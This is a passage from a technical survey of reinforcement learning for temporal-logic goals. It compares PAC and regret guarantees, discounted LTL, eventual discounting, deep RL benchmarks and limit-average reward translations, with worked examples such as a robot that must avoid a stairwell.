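For reachability goals, the algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best success probability. After n samples of an action, it subtracts a margin of √(ln(1/η)/(2n)) from each outcome's observed frequency, so the true probability is very likely higher than the result. The leftover probability could belong to any outcome, so the algorithm counts it as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. Suppose an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability, and five samples show the goal once and the dead end four times. For η = 0.1 the margin is 0.48, so the dead end has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the success probability is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the bounds are typically about 0.45 and 0.55.

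A user can stop the algorithm at any time and get an interval that contains the true value with the required confidence. The interval may span the whole range from 0 to 1, which is uninformative. Ashok and colleagues also prove that, for any desired width, some schedule of simulations achieves it, but the number of simulations required is infeasible.

The experiments covered 16 combinations of model and property, 11 with MDPs and 5 with two-player games, and each run lasted up to 30 minutes. Given only p_min, the algorithm produced an interval narrower than 0.1 in 6 cases and no information in 5. When it also knew how many different successors each action had, every interval was narrower than 0.1, and 15 of the 16 were narrower than 0.01. On a wireless network model with 2,954 states, this extra knowledge reduced the width from 0.87 to 0. A 2014 PAC algorithm, also based on p_min, would have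 needed more than 10³⁰⁰ steps before its first update in 15 of the 16 cases.

Ashok and colleagues consider knowing p_min a light assumption in many settings. Chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and for a model written in a modelling language, a program can read the smallest probability from the text. A physical robot has no comparable source for this bound, since its wheel might slip once in ten thousand steps or once in ten million. If the designer sets p_min too high, the algorithm may classify a region as one the system cannot leave when it can, and report a wrong interval with high confidence. Palasamudram and colleagues instead try smaller and smaller values in stages, which ensures convergence in the limit but loses the PAC guarantee.

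### Knowing when behaviour starts to repeat

Perez and colleagues define the ε-recurrence time, which requires no separate knowledge of the graph. For a fixed policy, it is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some closed region twice. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies. Within this time, the states that a run keeps revisiting are very likely those that it will revisit forever.

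In M₂, an agent that always chooses a₁ looks safe until the rare transition happens. With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, the recurrence time is about 3,000 steps and grows in proportion to 1/δ. Fu and Topcu's mixing time is at most 1 here because it depends only on the optimal policy.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, also explores by treating unknown transitions as successes. It computes the best policy for its current model, runs it for T steps from the start and updates the counts. It stops once the policy can reach only well-sampled transitions within T steps. With probability at least 1 − η, the result is then within 6ε of the optimum. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε from the optimum is at most of order

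|S|³ · |A| · T³ / ε⁴

with probability at least 1 − 2η.

Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid in which the agent must visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state. The algorithm ran for about 40 minutes, and every observed run ended with an optimal policy, although the theorem guarantees only an error of at most 0.3. In a second test, on a chain of eight states, far fewer samples than the formula requires were usually enough, so the formula is very conservative, at least on problems this small.

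The recurrence time is as hard to know in advance as the mixing time. Perez and colleagues show how to bound it when p_min is known:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|)

For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this allows T to be about 600 billion, and the sample bound contains T³. The guarantee from this route is therefore of no practical use to a designer who knows only p_min.

### Knowing how far away the goal is

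In 2024, Jakub Svoboda and colleagues proposed a different quantity for reachability goals, the expected conditional distance. It is the expected number of steps to the goal under an optimal policy, counting only the runs that reach it. For the *slow* action with success probability q = 0.001 per step, this distance is 1,000 steps.

If this distance is at most L, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction L/H of the successful runs take longer than H steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses the deadline H = 2(L + 1)/ε, which is 20,020 steps for L = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. This deadline lowers the success probability by at most ε/2, so learning a policy within ε/2 of the best one for the deadline gives a total error of at most ε. The bound L in effect reduces an unbounded goal to a finitary one.

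Engineers may find L easier to estimate than p_min, since they often know roughly how long a successful attempt takes. But the guarantee depends on that estimate. If it is too low, the deadline is too short and can favour *fast* over *slow*, as in the earlier example with H = 1,000.

For goals that require repeated visits, a time bound of this kind is not enough. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study an agent that should visit one set of states infinitely often with the highest possible probability, while visiting another set infinitely often with at least a required probability. A delivery robot might have to serve its customers again and again and still keep a 95% chance of always returning to its charger. They let the learner sample any action in any state, and find that it needs

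1/p + B/ε²

samples per state and action, up to logarithmic factors. B bounds the expected time before a run enters the region where it remains, for the worst memoryless deterministic policy and starting state. The number p is a lower bound on the non-zero probabilities of transitions inside maximal end components, those that are not part of a larger one. Wagner and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better. For reachability alone, B/ε² samples suffice.

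Their example shows why the term 1/p is necessary. One action leads with probability 1/2 to a state that satisfies the goal forever. The other leads to a pair of states in which the agent returns to the target with probability β per attempt. This second action succeeds with certainty if β is positive, however small, and fails if β is 0. Every policy settles within two steps in both cases, so B does not depend on β, and the agent needs about 1/β samples to learn whether a return is possible.

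The size of each quantity in three of the examples shows which of them register a rare transition.

| Quantity | M₁ and M₂, δ = 0.001 | Reaching h, p = 0.001 | Rare return, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing time of the optimal policy, ε = 0.05 | at most 1 | about 3,000 | at most 2 |
| Settling time B | about 1,000 | 1,000 | at most 2 |
| Recurrence time, ε = 0.05 | about 3,000 | about 3,000 | a few thousand |
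| p_min | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Only the recurrence time and p_min reflect the difficulty in all three, but they also depend on rare transitions that don't matter. A loose tile in a corner that the robot never needs to visit can make both guarantees useless for the whole building. The bound of Wagner and colleagues requires a simulator that can start in any state, which a designer can arrange in software but rarely with a real robot.

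### What low regret promises

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of optimal while it learns. Suppose the agent acts in episodes that each start in the initial state. The regret after K episodes is the sum over these episodes of the gap between the best satisfaction probability and that of the policy in use. It is at most K. An algorithm is regret-free if its regret grows more slowly than K, so that the average regret per episode tends to 0.

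*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (Majumdar et al., 2024) gave the first regret-free algorithm for LTL. It starts with reach-avoid goals, in which the agent must reach a target without entering a bad state. An episode might never reach the target or a bad state, so the algorithm gives each episode its own deadline and classifies it as fast or slow. General LTL goals reduce to reach-avoid goals once the transition graph is known. The algorithm learns this graph separately using a known minimum transition probability, so the result depends on the same kind of assumption as the PAC algorithms.

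Low regret guarantees only good average performance. Suppose the best policy always succeeds, and a learner uses it except in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, where it uses one that is certain to fail. After 10,000 episodes its regret is 100, or 0.01 per episode, and the average keeps falling even though the learner never stops failing. Palasamudram and colleagues also object that regret-free learning permits infinitely many non-optimal policies. Occasional failures may be acceptable for a warehouse delivery robot, but an engineer who wants to stop training and install the current policy needs to know that that policy is good.

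Regret also accumulates per episode rather than per step. In the example of Yang and colleagues, one episode that lasts until the agent leaves g reveals which action leads to h. That episode adds at most 1 to the regret but takes 1/p steps on average.

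## Discounting built into the goal itself, from 2022

Under Theorem 1, a reward is faulty if it can favour a policy with a lower satisfaction probability. One response is to keep the discounting and argue that the goal is at fault. Suppose *slow* succeeds with a probability of one in a trillion per step, and the robot takes ten steps per second. It then needs more than 3,000 years on average, but its satisfaction probability is 1, so it ranks above a *fast* option with an even chance of succeeding at once. Few designers would agree with that ranking. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, note that in practice people often prefer a policy that makes progress in fewer steps, even if it is slightly less likely to satisfy the formula.

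The other argument concerns learning. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, use an example closely related to the one behind Theorem 9. One of two actions keeps the agent safe forever, the other fails with a tiny probability δ per step, and no fixed number of samples can show which is which. Suppose a run is instead scored by 1 − λᵏ, where k is the number of safe steps and λ is a discount factor. With λ = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the wrong action scores about 0.9999 on average and the right one scores 1, so either choice is close to optimal even if the learner still can't tell them apart.

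Discounted objectives also suit the standard algorithms, many of which need a discount factor below 1 to converge. A fixed deadline would make goals learnable too, but it would limit what they can express. Alur and colleagues point out that on finite runs, G F p and F G p both mean only that p holds at the end.

### Discounted LTL

Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman introduced discounted LTL in 2014 for checking known systems. The 2023 paper applies it to MDPs with unknown probabilities. Three of the four people who proved Theorem 1 and three of the designers of the sink scheme worked on the 2023 paper.

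A formula of discounted LTL looks like an LTL formula, except that each temporal operator carries a discount factor λ below 1. Its value on a label sequence is a number between 0 and 1:

- A proposition has value 1 if it holds at the first position and 0 otherwise.
- ¬φ has value 1 minus the value of φ.
- φ ∨ ψ has the larger of the two values, and φ ∧ ψ the smaller.
- X_λ φ has λ times the value of φ from the next position.
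- φ U_λ ψ has the best value over all positions i at which ψ might take over. The value for a given i is the smallest of λⁱ times the value of ψ at i and λʲ times the value of φ at each earlier position j.

F_λ p therefore has value λⁿ if p first holds at position n, and 0 if it never holds. G_λ p has value 1 − λᵐ if p first fails at position m, and 1 if it never fails. The agent maximises the expected value of the formula. When every λ is 1, the definition reduces to ordinary LTL.

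Take the robot that should reach its charger and never enter the stairwell, written as F_λ charger ∧ G_λ ¬stairwell with λ = 0.99.

| Run | F_λ charger | G_λ ¬stairwell | Value | Original goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| charger at step 10, stairwell never | 0.904 | 1 | 0.904 | met |
| stairwell at step 2, charger at step 3 | 0.970 | 0.020 | 0.020 | violated |
| charger at step 3, stairwell at step 500 | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.970 | violated |

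The third run violates the original goal but still scores higher than the first, which meets it. It is reasonable to prefer that the robot reach the charger sooner, but a designer who wants it to stay out of the stairwell usually means for the whole run, not just the first few hundred steps.

Discounted LTL handles repeated visits better than a reward of 1 per visit does. The value of G_λ F_λ b depends on the worst wait for the next b, with later waits counting for less. In the *steady* and *gamble* example with λ = 0.99, the safe loop has value 0.990 and the gamble 0.9, so the agent correctly chooses *steady*. It prefers the gamble only if b occurs in the safe loop at most once every 12 steps. Discounted LTL doesn't fix the leaking loop example. With a leak of 0.001, the loop has value 0.91, the same as in the sink scheme with ζ = 0.99, which is still higher than the value of the right choice.

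### From a discounted formula to a reward machine

If all operators share the same λ, Alur and colleagues can turn any formula into a reward machine whose discounted sum equals the formula's value on every run. This does not contradict Theorem 1, because the goal itself contains the discounting.

Each half of the robot's formula has a simple machine. For G_λ ¬stairwell, the machine gives a reward of 1 − λ at every step until the robot enters the stairwell and 0 from then on, so the discounted sum is 1 − λᵐ. For F_λ charger, the machine gives 0 until the robot reaches the charger and 1 − λ at that step and every later one, so the discounted sum is λⁿ.

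The value of the conjunction is the smaller of these two sums. Its machine runs both halves together and gives whatever reward keeps its own total equal to the smaller total so far. To do this, it stores the gap between the two totals after t steps, divided by λᵗ. From then on, neither half can add more than λᵗ to its total. Once the stored number reaches 1, the half with the smaller total can never overtake the other, so the machine continues with only the smaller one.

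Suppose again that λ = 0.99 and that the robot has reached neither the charger nor the stairwell. The safety half has earned 1 − λᵗ and the charging half has earned nothing, so the stored number is λ⁻ᵗ − 1. It reaches 1 at step 69, and a robot that hasn't charged by then no longer loses anything by entering the stairwell. If the robot charges at step 10, both halves earn the same amount afterwards, and the gap between them stays at 0.096. The stored number then reaches 1 at step 234, and from that step on the robot loses nothing by entering the stairwell.

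The machine is finite because the stored number takes only finitely many values before the machine drops one half. Nested formulas need more bookkeeping. For F_λ φ, the machine runs a copy of φ's machine from each step at which φ might begin to hold, and drops a copy once it is too far behind to catch up. Because the machine has finitely many states, an optimal policy needs only finite memory, and any algorithm for discounted rewards can learn one.

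The memory needed can still be large. The formula G_λ p ∧ F_λ ¬p would be a contradiction in ordinary LTL, without the discounting. With discounting, the best compromise is to keep p true until the step k where λᵏ is about one half, and then make it false. The agent has to count to 69 when λ = 0.99, and to about 693 when λ = 0.999.

### When the discount factors differ

Discounting safety more slowly than charging fixes the stairwell problem. With a factor of 0.99999 for G, entering the stairwell at step 500 reduces the value of the run to 0.005. However, the possible future rewards for safety and charging now shrink at different rates, so the machine can no longer compare them on a common scale.

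Alur and colleagues prove that finite memory isn't always enough in this case. In their example the agent waits in s₀ for a random number of steps k₀. It then moves to s₁, where p₁ holds, stays for a number of steps k₁ that it can choose, and finally moves to s₂, where p₂ holds forever. The goal is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ p₁ ∧ F_λ₂ p₂ with λ₁ < λ₂, and a run has value

min( λ₁^k₀ · (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀+k₁) )

A longer stay in s₁ raises the first term and lowers the second, so the best k₁ is where they are about equal. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best k₁ is about 127 steps after a wait of 10 and about 475 after a wait of 50. Because the best k₁ keeps growing with k₀, and every k₀ has positive probability, the agent has to remember a number with no upper limit.

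| Goal | Memory for an optimal policy | Planning with known P | PAC learning with unknown P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted sum | finite | solved | possible |
| LTL | finite | solved | impossible |
| Discounted LTL, equal factors | finite | solved | possible |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | infinite in some cases | open | possible |

The last row looks odd, since learning seems harder than planning. The reason is that planning asks for an exactly optimal policy and PAC learning only for a nearly optimal one. If λ_max is the largest factor in the formula, two label sequences that agree up to step T differ in value by at most ε once

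T ≥ log(ε) / log(λ_max)

For ε = 0.1 and λ_max = 0.99, this gives 230 steps. The algorithm unrolls the MDP for T steps, stores the full label history in each state, and gives the formula's value as the reward at the end. Existing PAC algorithms can solve this finite problem. The algorithm mainly shows that learning is possible and is not very practical, because even one proposition has 2²³⁰ possible histories over 230 steps. When the discount factors are equal, a learner can use the reward machine instead.

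### Eventual discounting

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, keep the satisfaction probability as the target and discount only the steps that earn a reward. The agent gets 1 in each accepting state of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, and maximises

V = E[ Σᵢ Γᵢ · 1(accepting at step i) ]

where Γᵢ is γ to the power of the number of accepting states before step i. Time spent between accepting states costs nothing. This is the sink-free scheme that Hahn and colleagues had proposed in 2020, with γ in place of ζ. Voloshin and colleagues add an error bound that doesn't require a finite environment and has nearly the same form as the one for the sink scheme. Let O be the expected number of accepting states in a failing run under the policy, and Pr its satisfaction probability. Then, with the natural logarithm,

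Pr ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ Pr + log(1/γ) · O

They conclude that the policy with the highest V has a satisfaction probability at most 2 · log(1/γ) · O_max below the best, where O_max is the largest O of any policy. The factor 2 is unnecessary because (1 − γ)V is never less than Pr.

In the leaking loop with leak 0.001, O_max is about 1,000. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 20, which is useless because two probabilities can differ by at most 1, and the agent does choose the loop. For the theorem to guarantee a loss below 0.1, γ must be above 0.99995. As with the earlier schemes, a designer can't calculate this threshold without the transition probabilities.

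With infinitely many policies, O_max can be infinite. Some policies then fail only after arbitrarily many accepting visits, and Voloshin and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". They reply that computers have finite precision, so the number of policies and O_max are finite in practice. This is true but helps little, because a finite O_max can still be far too large for any usable γ. They also argue, more convincingly, that a policy that looks successful for that long may be good enough, but this is a reason to change the goal, as discounted LTL does.

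Eventual discounting does not guarantee exact agreement with the satisfaction probability at any fixed γ, and it lacks the two main advantages of discounting, a preference for speed and PAC-learnability. For a reachability goal, failing runs have no accepting states, so (1 − γ)V equals the satisfaction probability for every γ. The impossibility proof of Yang and colleagues therefore applies directly, and Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge that the general problem is not PAC-learnable.

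### Counterfactual replay and its experiments

Rewards for accepting states are rare early in training. The replay method of Voloshin and colleagues, like Shao and Kwiatkowska's counterfactual imagining, stores each real transition once for every state the automaton could have been in. It also stores every jump the automaton allows, since jumps leave the environment unchanged.

Suppose the agent should repeatedly visit a yellow zone and then a red one. Without replay, it gets no reward until it happens to visit both in that order. Replay counts reaching red as a success from the automaton state in which the agent has already visited yellow, so the agent can learn the two steps separately.

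Q-learning can use these transitions one at a time, but policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, need the rewards of whole runs. To supply them, the learner rebuilds each recorded run from every possible starting state of the automaton and adds a copy for each moment when a jump was possible.

The experiments cover seven combinations of environment, goal and algorithm, each run with 10 random seeds. The environments are a 10 × 10 grid, a small Pacman game in which the ghost chases the agent with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves at random, a continuous plane with coloured zones, and a simple driving simulator. The Q-learning runs used γ between 0.95 and 0.999 and episodes of 20 to 100 steps. Replay clearly sped up learning in every environment except the driving simulator, and the final policies appeared to carry out their tasks.

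These results support the replay method but provide little evidence about eventual discounting. The experiments compared the same algorithm with and without replay, and no run used ordinary discounting. Only the Pacman game involves chance. Voloshin and colleagues report learning curves but no satisfaction probabilities. They call computing these probabilities outside finite environments an open problem, but the grid and the Pacman game are both finite. With γ = 0.95, the value used in the plane environment, their bound exceeds 1 once O_max reaches 10.

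### Deep reinforcement learning from LTL in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods train neural networks in continuous environments, and the main ones discount every step. DeepLTL, which Jackermeier and Abate presented in 2025, trains a single policy for many formulas. During training, the policy learns to follow sequences of instructions of the form "reach this while avoiding that". Given a new formula, DeepLTL builds its automaton, lists the paths to an accepting cycle, and follows the path with the highest estimated value.

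Jackermeier and Abate extend the bound for eventual discounting to averages over many formulas, but then choose a different objective, which gives a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with ordinary discounting. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the highest satisfaction probability, and say they chose it for efficiency. That reason is sound for reachability, where the objective is proportional to the value of F_λ p. For repeated visits, the objective rewards frequency and ranks *gamble* above *steady*. Discounted LTL also rewards promptness but ranks the two correctly, so efficiency doesn't by itself justify this reward. Jackermeier and Abate mention the connection to discounted LTL but leave it to future work.

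In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) train an agent for one formula at a time, with separate networks for progress and safety. The progress network estimates the discounted reward for accepting states, with γ = 0.99. The safety network estimates the worst future safety score, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimated reward among those this network rates as safe. The convergence proof requires the safety network's discount factor to approach 1. In the experiments it starts at 0.80 and stops at 0.98, because higher values made learning inaccurate.

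That cap limits how far ahead the agent can detect danger. Suppose the safety score is 1 until an unavoidable violation and −1 from then on. A state j steps before the violation then has the value 1 − 2 · 0.98ʲ, which is positive for j of 35 or more, so it counts as safe. This may do no harm in open spaces, where a robot can turn away at the last moment.

Manganaris and colleagues tested five tasks on a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot, in episodes of 1,000 steps. On the four finite tasks, their method succeeded in 60 to 100% of episodes. In the fifth, the robot had to alternate between two places forever while avoiding an unsafe region, and an episode counted as a success if the robot stayed safe and completed at least one loop. Success rates were 62.5%, 82.5% and 77.5%, while two earlier methods scored 0. Replacing the worst-case safety estimate with an ordinary discounted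 sum of costs reduced success on the tasks with safety constraints from 75.4% to 4.6%. This suggests that discounted penalties handle safety badly in practice, though the change also altered what the network had to predict.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods that each train one policy for many formulas. The agents moved through a grid of letters, coloured zones, or the workspace of a robot arm. All five methods gave +1 for reaching a subgoal and −1 for touching something the agent should avoid. The discount factors were 0.94 for letters, 0.998 for zones and 0.99 for the arm. Each table entry gives results for letters, zones and the arm, in that order. The first results column shows the share of episodes that satisfied kinds of finite goals absent from training, and the second shows the share that broke a safety rule while pursuing goals that require repeated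 visits.

| Method | Success, new finite goals | Violations, repeated visits |
|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.01 / 0.04 / 0.00 | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.56 / 0.46 / 0.25 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.79 / 0.69 / 0.75 | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 0.70 / 0.71 / 0.95 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.06 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.94 / 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.04 / 0.00 |

GenZ-LTL, from the same group as the benchmark, is the only one of the five that treats safety as a hard constraint. For infinite goals, Guo and colleagues count violations and average the number of accepting visits over the runs without a violation, but they don't report a success rate.

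### Whether these tests could detect a loss from discounting

On the benchmark's finite goals, GenZ-LTL used the same discount factors as the other methods and succeeded in at least 94% of episodes, so discounting cannot have lowered its success rate by more than six percentage points. The lower scores of the other methods must come mainly from other causes, such as unfamiliar formulas and weak handling of safety.

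The tests could also hardly detect such a loss. Nobody knows the best achievable satisfaction probability in these environments, so a success rate of 0.71 may reflect discounting or merely incomplete learning. No task is designed to make the agent choose between a quick, risky route and a slow, certain one. The tests also have time limits, by default 75 steps for letters and 1,000 for zones, so the success rate favours speed, as discounting does, and an agent that would certainly succeed later counts as unsuccessful.

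These measures are even weaker for infinite goals. Counting accepting visits favours *gamble*, which, when it succeeds, shows b twice as often as *steady*. One completed loop is almost no evidence that the robot would continue forever. A loop that breaks with probability 0.00001 per step survives a 1,000-step test 99% of the time, although its probability of satisfying the goal is 0. Detecting the error would require small environments with known transition probabilities, where a model checker can compute both the optimum and the value of the learned policy, as Hahn and colleagues did for their 21 models.

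## Limit-average rewards before 2024: partial successes and a gap

A limit average does not depend on any finite stretch of a run, so an agent loses nothing by reaching the goal late. If the agent earns 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, *slow* has a limit average of 1 and *fast* has 0.5. These values are the same for any positive success probability of *slow*, however small, so there is no discount factor to choose.

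### Reachability and safety

Alur and colleagues turned this observation into their Theorem 2, an optimality-preserving translation from reachability and safety goals to limit-average rewards. The translation uses the same two-state machine for both goals, and replacing every reachability reward r with 1 − r gives the safety rewards.

| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward for F p | Reward for G ¬p |
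|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no p so far) | without p | u₀ | 0 | 1 |
| u₀ (no p so far) | with p | u₁ | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ (p has occurred) | any | u₁ | 1 | 0 |

For F p, a run that reaches p after a million steps earns 0 per step until then and 1 per step afterward, so its average tends to 1. A run that never reaches p has average 0. The expected limit average therefore equals the satisfaction probability for every policy in every MDP, so a policy that is optimal or near-optimal for the reward is also optimal or near-optimal for the goal. When the goal is to see b at every step, the safety machine correctly gives the leaking loop value 0 and the option with an even chance of lasting safety value 0.5.

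The machine takes only labels as input. Alur and colleagues call such a machine an abstract reward machine because a designer can write it without knowing the environment's states or actions.

### Why "infinitely often" is harder

For G F b, the obvious reward is 1 for each b. The limit average is then the long-run frequency of b, but the goal only requires b to occur infinitely often. *Steady* earns 0.5 and *gamble* earns 0.9, so the agent chooses *gamble*, the same mistake as with discounting. A run in which b occurs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on meets the goal but has average 0.

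Adding memory to the machine fixes only some cases. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each b and for each of the nine steps that follow it. *Steady* now averages 1, and the agent chooses correctly. But a safe loop that shows b once every 100 steps averages only 0.1, so the agent again prefers the gamble. Rewarding more steps after each b leaves the same problem for loops where b is rarer.

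Alur and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that every label-only machine has this weakness. Suppose one of them preserved optimality for G F b in all MDPs, with its rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A cycle of machine states is called positive if the machine reads b at every step, and negative if it never reads b.

1. Every positive cycle must have a higher average reward than every negative one. To see this, let the agent choose between an environment that keeps the machine in the positive cycle forever and one that keeps it in the negative cycle. Only the first choice meets the goal. The machine has finitely many cycles, so there is a smallest gap ε > 0 between the two kinds.
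2. Take a part of the machine that it can never leave and whose states it can always revisit. Feed it labels without b until a state repeats. This gives a negative cycle, with some length k and average reward r. From a state on this cycle, feed the machine one b and then whatever labels bring it back to the same state. Let this detour take k′ steps.
3. Build a loop that goes round the negative cycle m times, makes the detour once and starts again. It shows b infinitely often, so it meets the goal. The detour earns at most 1 per step, so the loop's average is at most r + k′/(mk + k′). For large enough m, this is at least ε/2 below the average of any positive cycle.
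4. Now let action a₁ lead to a positive cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead state without b, and let a₂ lead to the loop from step 3. If p is close enough to 1, a₁ earns more, although a₂ succeeds with certainty and a₁ does not.

For the machine that gives reward 1 for each b, k = k′ = 1 and ε = 1, so m = 1 is enough. Then b occurs at every second step of the loop, and the proof reproduces *steady* and *gamble*.

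Theorem 3 is weaker than Theorem 1, which covers rewards that depend arbitrarily on the whole history. In Theorem 3, the designer fixes one machine for all environments, and the proof then builds an environment too large for it. This leaves open whether machines that read states and actions, or a different label-only machine for each set of states, could work. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* later settled this question with machines that read whole transitions.

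The proof also relies on a dead state. An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other with positive probability, so a communicating MDP has no dead states. In such an environment, a reward of 1 for each b works for G F b. The best achievable average is the same from every state, and it is positive if b can recur. Almost every run of an optimal policy then earns this average, whereas a run in which b stops occurring earns 0. The agent still prefers frequent occurrences to rare ones, but this preference no longer lowers its probability of success.

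### The case for averaging in continuing tasks

Most of the learners in the earlier sections return to the initial state whenever an episode ends. Continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre, do not allow this, so the agent has to learn in a single run without resets. It is then natural to require that the agent can recover from every mistake.

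*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) argues that discounting suits such tasks poorly. Much of its case comes from *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), which starts from the usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy as one that has the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store any policy in a table. But a neural network can represent only some policies, and one of these may be better from some states while another is better from others. To compare them, the designer has to decide how much each state counts.

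Judging a policy only by its discounted value from the start state gives more weight to the early part of a run, even though the run may never return to that state. The alternative is to average the discounted values of all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them, but then the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best. If the agent's state follows the policy's long-run distribution at one step, it does so at every later step too. Each step then has the same expected reward r̄, and the discounted sum is r̄/(1 − γ). For any γ, maximising this sum means maximising the average reward.

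Standard algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state rather than maximising this weighted sum, so their choice depends on γ. Naik and colleagues give an example in which going left earns 1 at once and going right earns 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, going right has twice the average reward, but a discounting agent chooses it only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ above about 0.84. The threshold again depends on the unknown environment, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

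Later work has weakened the practical side of this argument. *Reward Centering* (2024) shows that discounted methods can do much better in continuing tasks if the learner subtracts the average reward from every reward. Without this step, all values share a common part of r̄/(1 − γ), which is 500 for r̄ = 0.5 and γ = 0.999 and can hide small differences between actions. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) measures performance by average reward but trains discounted algorithms, partly because a large enough γ also yields an average-optimal policy. However, in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025), a deep learning algorithm that uses a form of centering still gets worse on some tasks as γ grows. A discounted algorithm may still be a suitable tool for a continuing task, even though the average better states what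 the task requires.

Naik and colleagues hold that the start of a run deserves no special weight. That is reasonable for keeping a data centre cool, but under a temporal goal such as G ¬stairwell, a single early mistake makes the whole run a failure.

### Goals that a bad start cannot spoil

Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict their translation to absolute liveness goals. A non-empty set of label sequences is an absolute liveness goal if adding any finite sequence to the front of a member gives another member. An LTL formula φ expresses such a goal exactly when it is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ.

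| Goal | Absolute liveness? | Effect of a bad beginning |
|---|---|---|
| F p | yes | p still occurs later |
| G F p | yes | p still recurs |
| F G p | yes | p still holds forever in the end |
| G ¬q | no | one early q violates it |
| (¬q) U p | no | q may come before p |
| exactly one visit to the petrol station | no | an early visit makes the total too high |

Combining two such goals with "or" gives another, and so does combining them with "and", unless the two are incompatible. Not every liveness goal in the usual sense qualifies. Liveness requires only that every finite beginning can be extended to a success, which is true of "p holds at the first step, or q happens eventually". But a sequence that starts with p and never contains q meets this goal, and adding a step without p to the front makes it fail.

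Kazemi and colleagues point out that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula φ turns it into an absolute liveness goal. This can change the task a great deal. If G ¬stairwell becomes F G ¬stairwell, the robot may enter the stairwell any finite number of times. Similarly, putting F in front of "exactly one visit to the petrol station" allows any finite number of visits, as long as there is at least one.

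### Resetting the automaton instead of the environment

Even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. The 2022 paper illustrates this with F (G a ∨ G F b), which means that either a eventually holds forever or b occurs infinitely often. The automaton waits in its initial state until the agent guesses which of the two will happen, then moves permanently to a part that checks only that one. An agent that learns in a single run and guesses wrongly early on can explore the environment forever without being able to try the other part.

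The solution is an extra action in every state, which returns the automaton to its initial state q₀ and leaves the environment as it is. The reward machine has the same states as the automaton, which must be good for MDPs, and issues these rewards:

- 1 for an accepting transition
- c for a reset, where c is negative
- 0 for anything else

The product is now communicating. From any pair (s, q), the agent can travel to the environment's initial state s₀, whatever the automaton does on the way, and then reset to reach (s₀, q₀). From there it can reach every pair that was originally reachable.

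Resets would be unsound for most goals, since they erase the automaton's record of what has happened. For absolute liveness goals they are harmless as long as the agent eventually stops using them. After the last reset, the automaton reads the rest of the run from its initial state. If it accepts the rest, the whole run also meets the goal, because adding a prefix to a run that meets an absolute liveness goal never makes it violate the goal.

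By the same idea, the best satisfaction probability in this setting is always 0 or 1. If an attempt from (s₀, q₀) has any chance of reaching an accepting end component, an agent that fails can go back, reset and try again until it succeeds.

### How large the penalty has to be

The penalty must stop the agent from resetting forever. Let f be the long-run frequency of resets under some memoryless policy on the product. The other steps earn at most 1 each, so the average reward is at most

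f · c + (1 − f)

Let f_min be the lowest such frequency among the policies that never stop resetting. If c is below −1/f_min, all of these policies have a negative average reward. A policy that stops resetting averages at least 0, so the best policy must eventually stop resetting. If its average is 0, no policy can keep taking accepting transitions without resetting, so no policy can achieve the goal. If its average is positive, every region where its runs can settle has that same average and so contains an accepting transition, which means the policy achieves the goal with probability 1.

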